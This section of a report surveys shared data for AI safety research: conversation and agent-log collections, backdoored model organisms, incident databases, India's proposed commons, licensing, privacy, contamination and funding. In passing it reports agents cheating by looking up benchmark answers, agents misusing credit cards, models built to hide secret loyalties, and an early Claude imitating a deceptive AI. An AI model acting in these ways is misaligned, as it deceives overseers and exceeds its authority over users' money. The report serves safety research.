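Zhao and colleagues built *WildChat* (2024) by offering free use of ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversation. The first version had about a million conversations, and a 2025 version has 4.8 million. Researchers have to apply for access to the conversations that a filter flagged as toxic. Zheng and colleagues collected another million conversations for *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) from a website where people tried 25 chatbots. They left in the unsafe conversations, which other researchers can use to train filters and study jailbreaks.

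These collections only partly make up for the lack of access to company records. If severely distorted beliefs were as rare in them as in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude.ai, a million conversations would contain fewer than a thousand cases, which would be enough to study. But people probably confide less when they are trying a demonstration website and know that strangers may read what they write than when they are using a product every day.

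The most useful open repository of agent data may be the one that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues published with *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000 and released the logs of all 21,730 attempts. They used a language model to help search the logs and found agents that had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and others that had misused credit cards while booking flights. METR has released a smaller dataset, MALT, in which people have read and labelled thousands of agent runs for behaviour such as cheating or deliberately doing badly. Other teams can use the labels to check whether an automatic monitor catches the same behaviour.

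### Faulty models, model internals and incidents

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault to test ways of finding or removing it. The American standards agency NIST has published thousands of them for TrojAI, a government programme on detecting backdoors. The first TrojAI set contained 1,000 image-recognition models, half with a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 language models with *AuditBench* (2026), each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that it does not disclose when asked.

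Shared collections like these let two teams compare their detection methods on the same faults. The results may overstate how well both methods work, because a fault that someone planted in a few days of training could be easier to find than one that arose by accident over months.

Research on model internals also produces material worth keeping in a repository. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's internal activity into separate patterns, many of which match a recognisable idea. Neuronpedia, an open platform, lets researchers look up these patterns, label them and share their findings.

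Incident databases record harm that AI systems have done or nearly done. Volunteers and editors add cases to the AI Incident Database, mostly from news reports, and Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents from 2024. The OECD's monitor finds reports automatically. Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* gives an average of 324 incidents and hazards a month in 2025, up from 92 in 2022. That is about 3,900 a year, many times the AI Incident Database's 2024 total, but the OECD also counts events that could have caused harm and didn't. Some of the increase must come from journalists writing more about AI. Both databases miss most failures inside companies, and a news report seldom includes the transcript a safety researcher would want.

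| Collection | Size | Keeper | Terms | Use in safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | EleutherAI and partners | Open licence for each document | Training models from scratch |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | Pleias, a French company | Public domain or open licences | Training, tracing outputs to their sources |
| WildChat | 4.8 million conversations | Ai2 | Open, but toxic part on application | Studying how people use chatbots |
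| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | LMSYS, a research group | Own licence, which forbids passing on copies | Filters and jailbreaks |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 21,730 agent runs | Princeton University | Free download, encrypted | Finding misbehaviour that scores hide |
| AuditBench | 56 faulty models | Its research team | Free download | Comparing auditing methods |
| TrojAI | Thousands of models | NIST | Free download | Detecting backdoors |
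| Gemma Scope | Over 400 autoencoders | Google DeepMind | Open licence with attribution | Studying model internals |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,000 incidents | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Free download | Finding repeated kinds of harm |
| OECD monitor | About 300 reports a month | OECD | Free to search | Following trends |

### India's Trusted AI Commons

Governments have tried to create a shared repository for some of this. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). CPPR's *India AI Summit* describes the plan as a federated repository, meaning contributors would keep their own collections and link them together. It would offer evaluation tools, benchmarks and auditing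 methods, mainly for countries that can't afford to develop their own. India would host a small secretariat, and a steering group would meet twice a year.

Twenty-two countries, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, endorsed the plan, as did UNICEF. The United States did not, though it signed the summit's general declaration. According to the text in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, that declaration recognises a "voluntary and non-binding" commons.

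So far the commons is mostly a plan. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a framework document, and DGA Group said in February that the commons had yet to launch publicly. The OECD, working with Mozilla, the UK AI Security Institute and others, then asked developers to submit open-source tools for the "upcoming" commons by 31 March. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, also planned to contribute, according to the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co Chairs* (2026). As of early December, the commons still seems not to have launched publicly.

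The call for tools may still be useful, because the OECD adds the tools it selects to an existing catalogue. But the planned contents do not seem to include transcripts or model organisms, so even a successful launch would leave researchers without a common place to deposit them.

### One record from deposit to reuse

One transcript can show what an open repository would have to do. Suppose a university team tests an open-weight agent on office work at a fictional clinic, and in one run the agent sends a patient's file to the wrong doctor.

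The team first saves the run in a standard format. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software, produces logs that record each message, tool call, setting and score. The team then removes personal data. The patient is invented, but the agent searched the web and copied a real receptionist's name and telephone number. A program finds most such details and a person checks for the rest. The team replaces each real name with its own invented name, used throughout the log, because deleting all the names would also hide the agent's mistake.

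The description gives the exact model version, the company hosting it, the date, the instructions and who judged the run a failure. The team puts an open licence on its own prompts. It has no right to license the web pages the agent read, so it lists their URLs instead of including them. Navaie would also require a version number, a permanent identifier, a list of the software needed, notes on where everything came from and a named maintainer.

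Most users could then download the record without asking permission. If the team had withheld something, such as the full web pages, another group could apply for it by explaining why it needed the data and promising not to identify anyone or share copies.

Suppose a second group uses the record to test a monitor and notices that the clinic's address book listed two doctors with the same name. The run now looks more like a fault in the test than carelessness by the agent. The keeper publishes a corrected version 1.1 with a note, and keeps version 1.0 so readers can still check papers based on it. The second group cites version 1.1 by its identifier, so the first team gets credit for the record even though it turned out to be partly wrong.

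### Copyright and licences

An open repository can lose data that it doesn't have clear rights to share. Kandpal and colleagues report that copyright complaints forced the removal of the Pile, EleutherAI's first large corpus, from the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the Common Pile as its replacement. EleutherAI had trained its Pythia models on the original Pile, so anyone who wants to check which text a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint now has to find an old copy and accept some legal risk.

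The remedy is to collect only text whose owners have agreed to free reuse, but this is slow. People often repost copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". To avoid this, the team rejected whole sources with unreliable records, checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels one by one. The curation took two years, according to EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*. An open licence on a collection also may not cover the documents in it.

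A keeper should also store the licence of every document, so that it can remove disputed documents without withdrawing the rest. Common Corpus doesn't store licences for all its sources. Some licence errors will remain in any collection this large, partly because owners change their licences. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* suggests that only a change in the law to protect keepers from liability for minor errors would solve this.

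For text written by models, a depositor can't lift OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions on using it to build competing systems. A small monitor trained on Claude's transcripts probably doesn't compete with Claude, but a university's lawyers may not want to take the risk. It is also unsettled whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text, so Kandpal and colleagues excluded such output.

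Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by depositing transcripts from open-weight models with permissive licences. DeepSeek's licence for R1, for instance, expressly allows distillation. For closed models, the simplest remedy would be for each company to give standing permission to deposit and reuse transcripts for safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to support a shared public repository when they signed the Paris Declaration, so it would be reasonable to ask them first.

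### Personal data in chat logs

Users share private information with chatbots even when they have agreed to have their conversations published. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah and colleagues found personal details in 48% of the translation requests they examined and 16% of the code-editing requests. Removing names and addresses would not have removed all the private information, because some users described their drug use or sexual preferences in detail.

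AI models have also made it easier to identify the author of an anonymous text. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI, without the participants' names. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to match six of 24 scientist interviews to specific publications, and in some cases to one person. Scientists are easier to identify than most people because they publish descriptions of their work, but a quarter is a high rate for an attack that needs no special skill.

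A repository's keeper could run the same attack on its data before release. Testing a million conversations would be expensive, but a few thousand would give a fair estimate of the risk. If the risk is high, the keeper could publish labels and totals, and let approved researchers analyse the conversations on its own computers, as UK Biobank does with health records. This would keep the conversations under the keeper's control, though researchers would lose some freedom.

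### The LAION images

LAION-5B is the best-known AI dataset to be withdrawn. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022 as a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned images from the web. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew it immediately.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million, by comparing its list with digital fingerprints from child-protection organisations, so its staff did not have to look at the images. Spot-checking would have been unlikely to find links this rare. The fingerprints existed before 2022, and an earlier comparison might have avoided eight months without the dataset.

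After the cleaned release, other people still had the old list and models trained on it. LAION gave them a way to compare the two versions and delete the same links, but could not require them to. The LMSYS licence is stricter because it allows the keeper to demand that users delete their copies. This works only if the keeper knows who has the data, which is a good reason to register users even when the data are free.

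### Tests that end up in training data

Anything a safety repository publishes may end up in a later model's training data. BIG-bench, a large set of tests from 2022, includes a unique string in its files so that developers can recognise them and exclude them from training. But OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's training data had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench.

Safety transcripts that end up in training data can affect a model's behaviour as well as its scores. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described an early version of the model that sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in one of the company's own published experiments, transcripts of which had been included in the training text. Anthropic noticed and corrected the problem, but a company with less interest in safety research might not have recognised the source.

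The size of this danger is uncertain. Text about badly behaved AI had little effect on the models in Tice and colleagues' experiment, but those models were small. A large archive of detailed transcripts could also teach a model how researchers catch misbehaviour, which their experiment did not test.

Encryption gives better protection than a marker string. Kapoor and colleagues encrypted their agent logs. Anyone can decrypt them with published software, but web crawlers will collect only unreadable data. Encryption would not stop a determined developer, or an agent that has internet access and looks for the answers during a test. Test designers also have to block the repository's address.

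### Material that could do harm

Some records, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to attack a power station, would help people do damage. Navaie proposes four levels of release: publish the full record, black out the dangerous parts, share it only with vetted researchers, or announce it now and release it later.

A committee would choose the level of access. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one outside expert. The committee would have to state who might misuse the material and how, the likely harm, whether removing parts of the material would help, the level it chose and when it would reconsider. The restriction and the members' names would be public. Anyone could object, and a second committee with at least half new members would review the decision.

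The public log is the most valuable part, because researchers would at least know that a record exists and when they can request it again. But if a store receives 20,000 transcripts, a committee can't review each one, so the store would need general rules. For example, it could release transcripts of ordinary coding tasks automatically and require committee review for anything about biological weapons.

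*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A repository should therefore record who made each file, so that users can remove everything from a depositor they no longer trust.

### A common store of findings

Researchers may not hear about results even when the data are kept. Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Model Science*, point out that findings about particular models are scattered across papers, blog posts and internal documents. They propose something like Wikipedia for these findings. Each entry would describe one finding about one version of a model, use an agreed vocabulary for faults and link to the evidence. A non-profit consortium would run the site, check entries to different standards and warn developers before publishing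 dangerous weaknesses.

They follow the example of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods computer attackers use, which has become a standard reference in computer security. Attack methods may be easier to catalogue than faults in AI models, because a method can stay in use for years while companies replace their models every few months.

The catalogue would be more useful if it also recorded which model each one was built from. Biecek and colleagues note that developers have made more than 180,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If someone found a fault in one version of Qwen, developers who had built on it could get a warning. Each of their models would still need testing for the fault, because *aiXamine* found that models with the same base often behave very differently after further training.

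Navaie proposes a code under which researchers would register their plans and release data, checkpoints and testing software at the start of a study, so that others could find mistakes before the results influenced anyone. The full code would apply only to claims used to justify releasing a model or making policy. For early, speculative work, researchers would mainly have to label their guesses, list their uncertainties and declare any conflicts of interest.

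Registering the plan early seems right for nearly all experiments. Releasing everything early is harder to defend, because rivals could publish first and a developer could train its model on the test questions beforehand. A team could instead publish a digital fingerprint of its test files at the start and the files themselves at the end. Readers could then confirm that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the answers.

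### What researchers already share

AI researchers have become much more open without such codes. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

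The increase began before the conferences introduced checklists asking authors what they had shared. The share of papers with open code grew by 4.2 percentage points a year until 2018, and by 5.8 points a year after the first checklist in 2019. The checklists may have had more effect on the reporting of details that authors find dull. The share of papers naming the hardware used grew by half a point a year before the first checklist and by 7.6 points a year after it.

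Coakley and colleagues also estimate how many of the papers other teams could reproduce. An earlier study had managed to reproduce 86% of papers with open code and data, and 33% of those with open data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and another 27% had only open data, so:

estimated share = 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. The improvement is probably real, but the 86% figure is very uncertain because it comes from six successes in seven attempts. The true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 97% by the usual method.

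These figures are weak evidence of how often researchers deposit their own data, because a paper counted as having open data if it used at least one open dataset, even one that somebody else had published years before. The study also covers AI research in general. In Navaie's small sample of alignment papers, only one in ten met his stricter standard for openness.

### Paying for upkeep

At the earlier price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing one copy of the Common Pile costs about $1,900 a year. The agent logs from Kapoor and colleagues contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or 10 gigabytes, and cost about $2.40 a year to store. Reading all 21,730 logs for personal data and dangerous content, at 15 minutes each, would take one person about three years.

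A repository with six staff at an assumed $150,000 each would need $900,000 a year, less than a fifth of what the Protein Data Bank costs. If the nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration split this equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. Each could afford this, but they would have to keep paying after the launch, when funding the repository brings ministers less publicity. Biecek and colleagues warn that a catalogue of findings quickly loses its value if nobody maintains it.

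Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, argue that public money should pay for maintenance, and cite Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds the upkeep of open-source software. They also describe licences that require users to give money or shared equipment in return. Such a licence would make companies contribute, but a collection that charged some users would not count as open under the definition Kandpal and colleagues follow. A collection could avoid this conflict by charging for a fast connection while leaving the data free, as Wikipedia does with AI companies.

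AI companies could easily pay for the whole repository, and they would benefit from better tests. But keeping it independent would be difficult, since it would have to publish findings that embarrass its donors. Several companies that each paid an equal share of five years' funding up front, with no seats on the board, would have less influence than one company that renewed its gift every year.

Reliance on Hugging Face is a separate risk, because the company could change its prices or close, and a large part of the field's data would then have to be moved at short notice. Zenodo, a free archive that CERN runs for researchers in all subjects, could hold second copies of smaller collections. It gives each deposit a permanent identifier and normally accepts up to 50 gigabytes, which is enough for the agent logs but far too little for the Common Pile. Zenodo's staff do not check deposits for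 private or dangerous content, so the safety repository would still need its own reviewers.
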